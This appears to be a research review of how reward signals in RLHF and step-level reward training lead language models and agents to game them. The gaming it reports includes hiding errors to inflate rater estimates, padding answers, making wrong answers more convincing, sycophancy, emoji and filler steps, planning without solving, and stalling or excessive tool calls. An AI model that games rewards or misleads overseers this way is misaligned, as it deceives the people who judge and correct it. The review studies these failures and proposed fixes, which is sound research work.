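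The goblin case shows why raters may fail to notice what their rewards produce. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The problem became obvious only across many answers. The case doesn't explain why raters reward useless effort, since nobody took the goblins for a sign of hard work.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mathematically models raters who, like those watching the robot hand, see only part of what happens. The rater estimates an attempt's return from the visible part, and this estimate can be higher than the true return (overestimation error) or lower (underestimation error). Standard RLHF treats the estimates as accurate, so it favors whichever policy looks best to the rater.

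Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, usually by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater and has a larger average overestimation error.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true return.

In overjustification, the model gives the rater accurate information but sacrifices too much of the task to do so. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would give the adviser a fuller picture but leave no time for planning. The name alludes to the overjustification effect in psychology, but that is a different phenomenon, in which people lose interest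 in an activity after being rewarded for it.

They also prove that if RLHF picks a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults. On average, a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. If a policy is worse than the best one but looks better, it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

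In both of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. In the deceptive inflation example, the agent has installed a driver, which earns 1 point, and now tries to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the rater dislikes having information withheld. Suppose the installation works half the time.

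If the agent shows its errors, it ends with 11 points or −4, an average of 3.5, and the rater estimates this correctly. If it hides them, it ends with 11 or −5, an average of 3. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver. The rater thinks it equally likely that the agent failed silently (−5) or never tried (1), and so values this log at −2. Hiding errors then appears to average (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so RLHF would teach the agent to hide them. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that such a log concealed a failure.

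In the example of overjustification, the agent has installed the programming language Python, again worth 1 point. A second package is worth 5 points if the installation works and −1 if it fails, which happens half the time. Failures always appear in the log, but a success is normally silent. The agent can prove its success by printing a long log, but it loses 1 point for this because the rater doesn't want to read it. Suppose the rater is suspicious and thinks a silent log has only a 10 percent chance of meaning success.

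| What the agent does | True average return | What it seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the package quietly | 3 | 0.75 |
| Installs it with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after Python | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent learns padding here, because the long log scores higher although the quiet installation is better. If the rater is trusting instead, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that silence means success, stopping after Python seems to be worth 5.5 points, more than either way of trying to install the second package. The agent then stalls after Python and gets credit for the second package anyway.

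Lang and colleagues trained small programs on feedback from a simulated rater, and the programs' choices largely matched these calculations. Real raters are harder to model, and they may become suspicious after catching an agent hiding something. If raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, its work would on average look as good as it was, but they would then already know what the feedback was supposed to help them judge.

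### Length as a sign of effort

A long answer can look like the product of more work, and it may contain more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained language models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on three sets of preferences drawn from human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on a technical question site (Stack), and answers that a language model had written to be good or bad (RLCD).

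They grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. This shows how much of the increase in reward remains when length stays the same. They then trained other models by rewarding only length, up to a target. Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the answers of both kinds of model with those of the starting model.

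| Preferences | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Wins against starting model, normal RLHF | Wins, reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The models trained for length alone did about as well as those trained on the full reward model. The judges' own preference for long answers may explain part of this, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons, while the model trained for length won 56 percent with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers.

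The reward models also favored longer answers more strongly than raters did. On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer in 55.7 percent of comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had difficulty predicting most of the raters' choices, and the ones it predicted most confidently tended to favor the longer answer.

Answers didn't always need to be long to be preferred. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, but still beat the answers from normal RLHF in 57 percent of comparisons. However, the same balancing left the WebGPT reward model with 52.6 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

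### More convincing but no more correct

Singhal and colleagues measured reward and preference, neither of which shows whether an answer is true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's approval with known correct answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to test a program that a model had written. Wen and colleagues paid both groups more for correct judgments.

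For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on users' preferences between chatbots and another trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
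|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, special reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the special reward model, people misjudged 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the cause.

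This became a widely cited result, but the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't be used to judge whether an answer was correct. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly because it was given too little of the passage; about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from the visible text. When they reran the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

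Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose too. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result either.

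In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They say many training systems cut long texts and hurried raters can't check long sources. This fairly describes some oversight and is close to the situation Lang and colleagues analyze. But the original paper didn't mention these limits and presented its results as a consequence of normal RLHF.

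The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen when the overseer can't check the work than of what usually happens. The human results still matter, because arguments that a model had learned to aim at a judge without the passage also fooled readers who had the passage but were short of time. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study or test the special reward model. In the programming task, they found that training cut off about a third of the problems, but they doubted this explained most of the effect.

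### Have newer reward models outgrown these mistakes?

Engineers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well those efforts have worked in five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They prepared three answers to each of a set of school math problems: a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 477. A good reward model should score the short and wordy correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

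None of the five models reliably preferred correct answers regardless of length. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually recognized it when it was long, which suggests that the model was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

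Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to some answers, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is." When both answers were wrong, all five reward models still tended to favor the one without the doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. A language model trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding certain even when it is guessing.

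*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and a shorter one was right. It also cites a 2025 study in which models often used more words than necessary even when explicitly told to be concise.

Raters can also reward agreement. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a user who told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet." The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid raters, who have less reason to want flattery.

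The preference for longer answers has weakened or reversed in some newer reward models, while the preference for confident answers persists. It is less clear whether well-run RLHF still makes wrong answers more convincing to people, because nobody has repeated Wen and colleagues' human study with its flaws corrected.

### Telling useful effort from performed effort

Longer answers can be better. A student who works through a problem may avoid a mistake, and a doctor who lists a drug's side effects tells the patient something useful. So if a model's answers get longer after training, they aren't necessarily padded, though higher approval from raters doesn't prove that they have improved. A fairer test is whether more answers are correct after training than before, when the answers compared are of the same length and style.

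Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers are correct, whether short or long, but raters approve of 60 percent of the short answers and 80 percent of the long ones. If training only raises the share of long answers from half to all, approval rises from 70 to 80 percent while correctness stays at 70. If training instead raised correctness to 80 percent at both lengths, the model would have learned something besides writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues' comparison of answers of equal length is part of a test for this, but they measured reward instead of correctness.

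Even if correctness rises only because answers get longer, the extra length may be useful. An overseer can check this by adding filler to some answers and removing content from others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports such a test with five language models as judges. When the longer answer was more complete, all five identified it in 88 to 100 percent of cases. But most of them also generally preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A judge can therefore be good at detecting missing content and still reward filler.

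Some rewards don't seem to encourage longer answers. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) presents FLIP, a method in which a model reads an answer and tries to guess the question, and the reward is higher when the guess is closer. Rambling off topic makes the guess worse. Language models trained this way improved on every benchmark in the study without a matching increase in length. The benchmarks had checkable answers, so this is decent evidence that the models really got better.

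Keeping answers short doesn't guarantee that effort becomes useful. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with one of the leading reward models and subtracted points for every token. Its answers became shorter but also more confident. It got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The model might have lost some accuracy because it had less room to answer, but that wouldn't explain why it sounded more confident.

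Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of its answers together.

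## What happens when each step of a model's reasoning earns reward?

Ordinary RLHF scores only whole answers, but engineers training a language model on math problems can also reward each step of its written solution. The model can then earn more reward by adding steps, even unnecessary ones.

Engineers reward individual steps because a single reward at the end of a long solution doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, then rates the latest step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which rates only the complete solution.

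### What a step score measures

A process reward model learns from labeled steps, and human labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most widely used collection needed 800,000 of them to cover just 12,000 problems. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cheaper method, in which a language model completes the solution eight times from each step, and the step is labeled correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.

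Neither kind of label measures whether the solution needed the step. A pointless remark such as "Let's continue with the calculation" can score well on both, because it contains no mistake and a solver can still reach the answer after writing it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of reaching the right answer may be unrelated.

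### Why adding up the scores rewards padding

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in three steps, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. It then learns to insert five trivial steps before the last one, each scoring 0.95. The effect on its reward depends on how the engineer combines the scores.

| Rule | Three steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 7.35 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 |

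When the step rewards are summed, the total nearly triples although the solution is no better. Adding a reward for the correct answer doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct answer, but without discounting, six more trivial steps earn 5.7. Only the limit on solution length stops the total from growing.

The average also rises, because the trivial steps score higher than the real ones, but it can never exceed the highest step score. The minimum stays the same because the weakest step is still there.

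Adding up step rewards can be safe if no step earns a positive reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This reward is zero for a step that is certain to be correct and negative for any other, so an extra step can't raise the total. If we treat the scores in the example as probabilities, the total falls from −0.43 to −0.69 when the model adds the five steps. However, even a useful step lowers the total unless the scorer gives it a probability of 1.

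### A model that earned partial credit for an emoji

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a reward for correct answers plus the plain sum of its step scores. Its solutions grew longer as it added more and more steps. Many of these steps were short and useless, and eventually some consisted of a single word or an emoji.

One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's first step was "Understand pattern," which scored 0.98, and its fifth was "Solve," which scored 0.93, though neither step made any progress on the problem. Later steps included an emoji, which scored 0.20, and the word "nothing," which scored 0.13. The solution earned 146.42 points, and since no step can score more than 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

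The process reward model gave the emoji a lower score than the earlier steps. But because the step scores were summed, adding even a bad step increased the total reward as long as it scored above zero.

To check that the scores were responsible, Gao and colleagues edited a correct solution, either adding nonsense such as "Step done" at the end or repeating a step in the middle. Both edits raised the sum of the scores well above the original's. Subtracting a penalty for each step didn't prevent this. Averaging the scores instead of summing them still favored a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

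### The Clip and Delta rules

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. The first, Clip, uses a threshold η (the Greek letter eta):

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0)

A step that reaches the threshold earns nothing, and a weaker step loses points. With η = 0.85, the three-step solution earns 0, −0.05 and 0. Adding the five trivial steps leaves the total at −0.05. An emoji with a score of 0.20 would lose 0.65 points. The model therefore gains nothing by padding, though it can still add high-scoring steps without a penalty.

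The second rule, Delta, subtracts the score of the following step:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no step reward because the reward for the correct answer covers it. In the example, the three steps earn 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which total 0.9. With the five trivial steps, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, four zeros, 0.95 and 0, which also total 0.9. The total always equals the first step's score, because each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, and the last step's score is never used.

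Delta's terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, but Delta subtracts them in the opposite order. Its total reward also depends on the first step, which the model chooses. Delta therefore limits the reward for padding but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

With Delta, at any point before the last step, the remaining step rewards add up to the score of the step the model writes next. This makes Delta similar to TAMER, in which only the next piece of feedback counts, except that in Delta the later reward for a correct answer also counts.

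This leaves a small incentive to put off finishing. After the first two steps in the example, a trivial step earns a credit of 0.95, while the last step earns none. The step before the trivial one takes the corresponding loss, but earlier rewards don't count toward a step's credit in training. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a trivial step that reaches the threshold then scores zero.

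The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, after training with each reward.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Answers and the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Answers and Clip followed by Delta | 31.4% |

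The figure for the plain sum comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because the model got worse after that. Both rules clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear that they made step scores useful, since the best combination beat training on answers alone by less than one percentage point.

Gao and colleagues tried this combination on six models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. Compared with training on correct answers alone, it raised accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 points for five models and lowered it by 0.4 for the sixth. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. When the models chose their words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one, the step rewards improved all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. But most of the improvement over the original models came from rewarding correct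 answers.

### Rewarding only the weakest step

Engineers also use process reward models to choose the best of several finished solutions. They usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one mistake can ruin the whole argument. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) suggest using the same rule in training. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the weakest one a return equal to the lowest score, and gives later steps zero.

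An experiment compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on their minimum, using the same process reward model for both. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, even when the model also received rewards for some correct answers. After 80 updates, the model averaged about 30 percent on five math benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Since the main difference was how the scores were combined, this is strong evidence that the sum caused the early collapse.

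The models trained with the sum had learned to plan without solving anything. One problem asked for the value of

1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°

The model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Apply Known Trigonometric Sum Identities or Results" and "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value." It never substituted the numbers, which would have given 12.

This is stalling, and it may have begun as it did in an earlier response, which had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The plan scored well and the mistakes scored badly, so training on the sum of the scores made planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely. Skipping the calculations is an easier way for a model to avoid mistakes than getting them right. Parr's bicycle is in a similar position when turning toward the target risks a fall.

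The minimum prevents a good plan from making up for a bad calculation. But it doesn't penalize a model for leaving steps out. If the model in the three-step example wrote only its first step, its lowest score would rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

When Cheng and colleagues used the minimum without checking any answers, the model eventually developed an extreme version of this behavior. After about 270 updates, it began to reply to math problems with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model still gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right, so it scores a polite opening before any later text is available to show that the solution is missing. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent it.

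PURE also uses only an approximate minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight proportional to

e^(−score/T)

with T = 0.1, and adds up the results. The weights themselves add up to 1, so low scores count for more. In the example, this gives 0.84 for three steps and 0.88 for eight. Padding therefore still earns a little, though the total can never exceed the highest step score. A smaller T would bring the result closer to the true minimum, but the model did worse in a test with T = 0.01.

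### Splitting steps and merging them

An average seems to remove the reward for length, but a model can still raise it by changing what counts as a step. Rahman and colleagues tested this reward:

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the scorer rates the whole solution as correct and 0 otherwise. During training, the model began to split simple operations into several steps. One problem asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 updates, the model solved it in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39. The longer solution used separate steps to say that 17 was a number in base b, to write it as 1 × b + 7, and to simplify this to b + 7. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, so the extra steps were padding.

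Splitting a solution into more steps can raise its reward slightly. If the scorer marks one step wrong, the first part of the reward is 0.379 for a solution with 19 steps and 0.390 for one with 39. The training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their typical size, so when all 16 get the same verdict, even a tiny difference in the share of correct steps can have a large effect on what the model learns. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using step judgments, and this one gave the worst accuracy.

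They also saw solutions grow longer under a method that didn't use an average, in which a step kept its credit only if the step and the whole solution were judged the same way. As the solutions got longer, the scorer found fewer of their mistakes. Extra steps can therefore help a model both by raising the share of correct steps and by making errors harder to find.

Other ways of adjusting for length had the opposite effect. In one test, Rahman and colleagues gave each correct step in a K-step solution 1/K points, then subtracted the average reward of all steps in all solutions. Suppose the model writes one solution with a single correct step and another with ten. The single step earns 1 point and each of the ten earns 0.1, so the average is about 0.18. Subtracting the average leaves 0.82 for the single step and −0.08 for each of the ten. The model learned to put its entire solution into one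 step.

Cheng and colleagues also got one-step solutions when they subtracted an average step reward for every step the model wrote. Their software started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. It wrote as much text as before, but the process reward model could no longer score it step by step. The researchers fixed this by basing the subtraction on tokens instead of steps and using the same maximum length for every response.

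### When the check on the answer fails

Rewarding a final answer is a good way to stop padding only if the check recognizes a good answer. Rahman and colleagues found that the check could fail when they rewarded the scorer's verdict alone. In one problem, the model had to work out how many minutes a walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added an unrelated problem, multiplying a pair of numbers by −½, and solved that correctly. The scorer gave the whole response full marks.

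This trick led two of the three scorers tested to give perfect rewards within 50 to 100 updates, while the model's accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The trick didn't work on the third scorer until about update 400. Step rewards weren't the cause, since the model was rewarded only for the verdict. The remedy was a format rule that gave a response no reward unless it had exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

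Cheng and colleagues saw a different failure in a run that combined doubled step rewards with some answer checks. Training went well for 360 updates. At update 361, some long and highly repetitive responses reached the correct answer, and the checker rewarded them. By update 365, accuracy had collapsed, and the model went on to repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

The minimum rule didn't prevent this because the repeated steps weren't wrong. The process reward model's training data contained no such repetition, and the model didn't penalize it, while the answer checker evaluated only the result. Cheng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving repetitive responses no reward for a correct answer. This hardly helped because their detector only caught identical stretches of text, and the model being trained learned to repeat the same content in different words.

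### Critics that repeat themselves

The same problem can arise when models are trained to judge other models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a critique comparing two answers and then choose the better answer. If the overseer rewards only the choice, a model can earn half the rewards by guessing. Even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons, and 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique.

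Wang and colleagues therefore compared each critique with one written by a person. They first rewarded recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. The model began making far too many points, because an extra criticism could raise its recall but never lower it. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's:

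F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the person makes four points. A model that makes 20, including all four, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2. Its F1 score is therefore 0.33, too low for the bonus, which required a score above 0.5.

This worked for a while, but after longer training the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and it made worse choices even as its reward for critiques rose. Wang and colleagues don't explain how repetition raised the score. The language model comparing the critiques may have counted every copy. If the person makes two points and the critic makes one of them plus three unrelated ones, the F1 score is 0.33. If the critic repeats the matching point five more times and every copy counts, precision rises from 0.25 to 0.67 and the F1 score rises to 0.57, which is enough for the bonus.

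Wang and colleagues told the judge to check first whether the critic had made the same argument several times. This fix is sensible, but they don't report testing it separately. A judge that catches exact copies might still miss reworded ones, as Cheng and colleagues' detector did.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded models for sentences that agreed with a source text, and found that the models wrote correct sentences that added no information. It therefore penalized each sentence according to its similarity to the closest earlier one, using a program that compares meaning as well as wording. Penalizing a sentence for every similar earlier one would punish long solutions too much, because useful steps often return to the same subject.

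*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its process reward model is instructed to flag such loops, and each flagged solution loses 0.3 points unless it reaches the exact answer. This exception protects the reward for finishing, but it also lets a model pad a correct solution without penalty.

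### Where step rewards have helped

Despite these failures, judging the steps can be worthwhile. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess and check, because a lucky guess earns as much reward as a proper derivation, but this has not been tested in training. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning in math, where there are many possible answers, but did so much more often when they only had to choose between two options.

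The table below compares rewards based on outcomes alone with rewards based on both outcomes and process. Each row uses different models or tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | How the process counted | Outcome only | With process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Clip and Delta, plus correct answers | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum, no answer checks | 48.3% | 49.3% |
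| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum, plus checks on a tenth of the answers | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One verdict after judging every step | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Bonus for a good critique, only with the right choice | 61.6% | 63.4% |

Of Cheng and colleagues' 5-point gain, 4.5 points come from a single small set of contest problems. Their two other models improved by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with the gains spread more evenly, so the combination probably does help. The minimum rule more clearly speeds up training, since models using it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30 percent of the updates they needed when trained on answers alone.

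Rahman and colleagues' result is surprising because the scorer wasn't given the correct answers, while the comparison model was trained with them. The scorer had learned from another model's judgments, each made 16 times and settled by majority vote. It explained its judgment of each step before giving a verdict. Without these explanations, the trained model reached only 44.1 percent. The reward was a single verdict, so adding steps couldn't increase it.

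Wang and colleagues report a larger gain than the table shows, from 61.6 to 64.8 percent. But the 64.8 figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks, and the average over all seven is 63.4 percent. They also found that the bonus worked less well when a model could earn it despite making the wrong choice.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for step rewards. Small models trained with them solved 63.7 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 53.8 percent for models trained on final answers and 33.1 percent for untrained ones. However, models trained on a mixture of the two rewards, with nine tenths of the weight on final answers, solved only 49.3 percent, less than with either reward alone. The rewards alone don't easily explain this result, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

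Even a crude reward for effort doesn't always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. It wrote about six on average. Its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones (6.5 compared with 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. This doesn't rule out subtler tricks, but the model wasn't simply filling space. It had little reason to, because a fourth line earned no extra points.

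Engineers can also reward a step for how much it improves the chance of reaching the answer. *SHAPE* (2026) does this with a method based on potential-based shaping, using an estimate of that chance as the potential. A trivial step barely changes the estimate, so it earns almost no reward even if it is correct. The method also uses a discount factor that depends on the step's length. Its protection against padding depends on how accurate the estimate is, since a model could still gain reward from steps that make a solution look more promising than it is.

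Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in training is less clear. During training, a model can change its solutions to suit the scorer. Cheng and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

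## Do agents and robots learn to look busy?

Padding a math solution mostly wastes words. A software agent acts on files, databases and websites, and a robot acts on objects, so their useless steps can also cost money or do damage. In each turn, a software agent sends a command to a tool (a tool call), reads the result and decides what to do next. Both the number of turns and the amount of text it can handle are limited, so a long run of pointless calls may exhaust one of them before the agent answers.

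Engineers have rewarded agents for making calls, for completing parts of a task and for following a procedure that a judge approves of. In several experiments the agents became busier without improving, and in others they earned reward by doing too little.

### When an extra call costs nothing

*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on questions split into sub-questions. A small program supplied the answer to each sub-question when the agent called the program correctly, so a computer could count how many sub-questions the agent had solved.

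They compared three rewards. Suppose a task has n sub-questions, and the agent solves s of them with c calls. The first reward was the share solved, s/n. The second was the number solved per call, s/c. The third was the F1 score of these two, which simplifies to

2s / (n + c)

For a task with four sub-questions, the rewards work out as follows.

| What the agent does | Share solved | Solved per call | Combined |
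|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all four in 5 calls | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Solves all four in 20 calls | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Solves one in a single call and stops | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When Tian and colleagues rewarded agents only for the share of sub-questions they solved, the agents made more and more calls, their attempts became very long, and training collapsed. This differs slightly from Fido's loop, because a needless call earned no reward. But it carried no penalty, and any call might solve another sub-question, so the agents had no reason to stop.

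Rewarding only the number of sub-questions solved per call had the opposite effect. The number of turns fell sharply, and the agents became too timid for tasks that needed several steps. Training collapsed here too, though later. As the table shows, an agent that stalls by solving one easy sub-question and quitting gets full marks.

Training with the combined reward stayed stable. Under this reward, another call is worth making if its chance of solving a sub-question is greater than half the current reward. An agent that has solved nothing has a reward of zero, so any chance of success justifies a call. An agent that has solved three of four sub-questions in three calls has a reward of 0.86, so it should make another call only if its chance of success is above 43 percent.

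Tian and colleagues measured these failures directly by tracking the number of turns. They changed only the reward and kept the starting model, tasks and settings the same, so their results are good evidence that the reward caused both the excess and the timidity.

The trained agents' better results didn't depend on extra activity. On a benchmark of tool use over many turns, the larger model's score rose from 47.9 to 64.3 percent, while its average number of steps per sub-task fell from 3.7 to 3.1. The smaller model's score rose from 44.5 to 58.1 percent, while its average rose slightly, from 2.5 to 3.2 steps.

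A reward for economy also works better when agents have useless calls to avoid. Tian and colleagues normally gave the agents some irrelevant tools alongside the useful ones. When they left the irrelevant tools out, the agents did worse than in either version that included them. The researchers suggest this was because the agents never had to turn down a plausible but useless call.

### A bonus for every call

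Some agents stop using tools unless they are rewarded for it. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve contest math problems using code. At first its programs often failed because they used undefined variables or didn't print the result. Without a reward for tool calls, the model soon stopped writing code and reasoned only in text.

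A constant bonus for tool calls solved that problem, but the agent then made so many calls that it ran out of room for the final answer, and its accuracy fell. Qin and colleagues measured both changes during training, so this is an observed case of an agent looking busy.

Even a capped bonus can do this. Suppose each call earns 0.1 points, up to a total of 1, while a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing answer loses 1.

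| Attempt | Outcome | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without any calls | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails after 10 calls | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds without any calls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeds after 10 calls | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A failure can't outscore a success through calls alone, since the best failure earns 0 and the worst success earns 1. But ten calls raise a failure's score from −1 to 0. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so if all of them fail, it favors the ones with the most calls. This helps while the agent is learning to code but is harmful once it knows how.

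The cap also gives less protection on average than it does in a single attempt. If an agent makes k calls, up to ten, and succeeds with probability p, its average score is

2p − 1 + 0.1k

Each extra call is therefore worth as much as a 5-point rise in the percentage of problems solved. An agent that makes two calls and solves 80 percent of its problems scores 0.8 on average. One that makes ten calls and solves only 50 percent, because it often runs out of room, scores 1.0. Training would favor the second policy, even though no failure outscores a success.

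To remedy this, Qin and colleagues phased out the bonus during training. In the example, cutting the bonus to a fifth of its size gives the first policy an average of 0.64 and the second 0.2.

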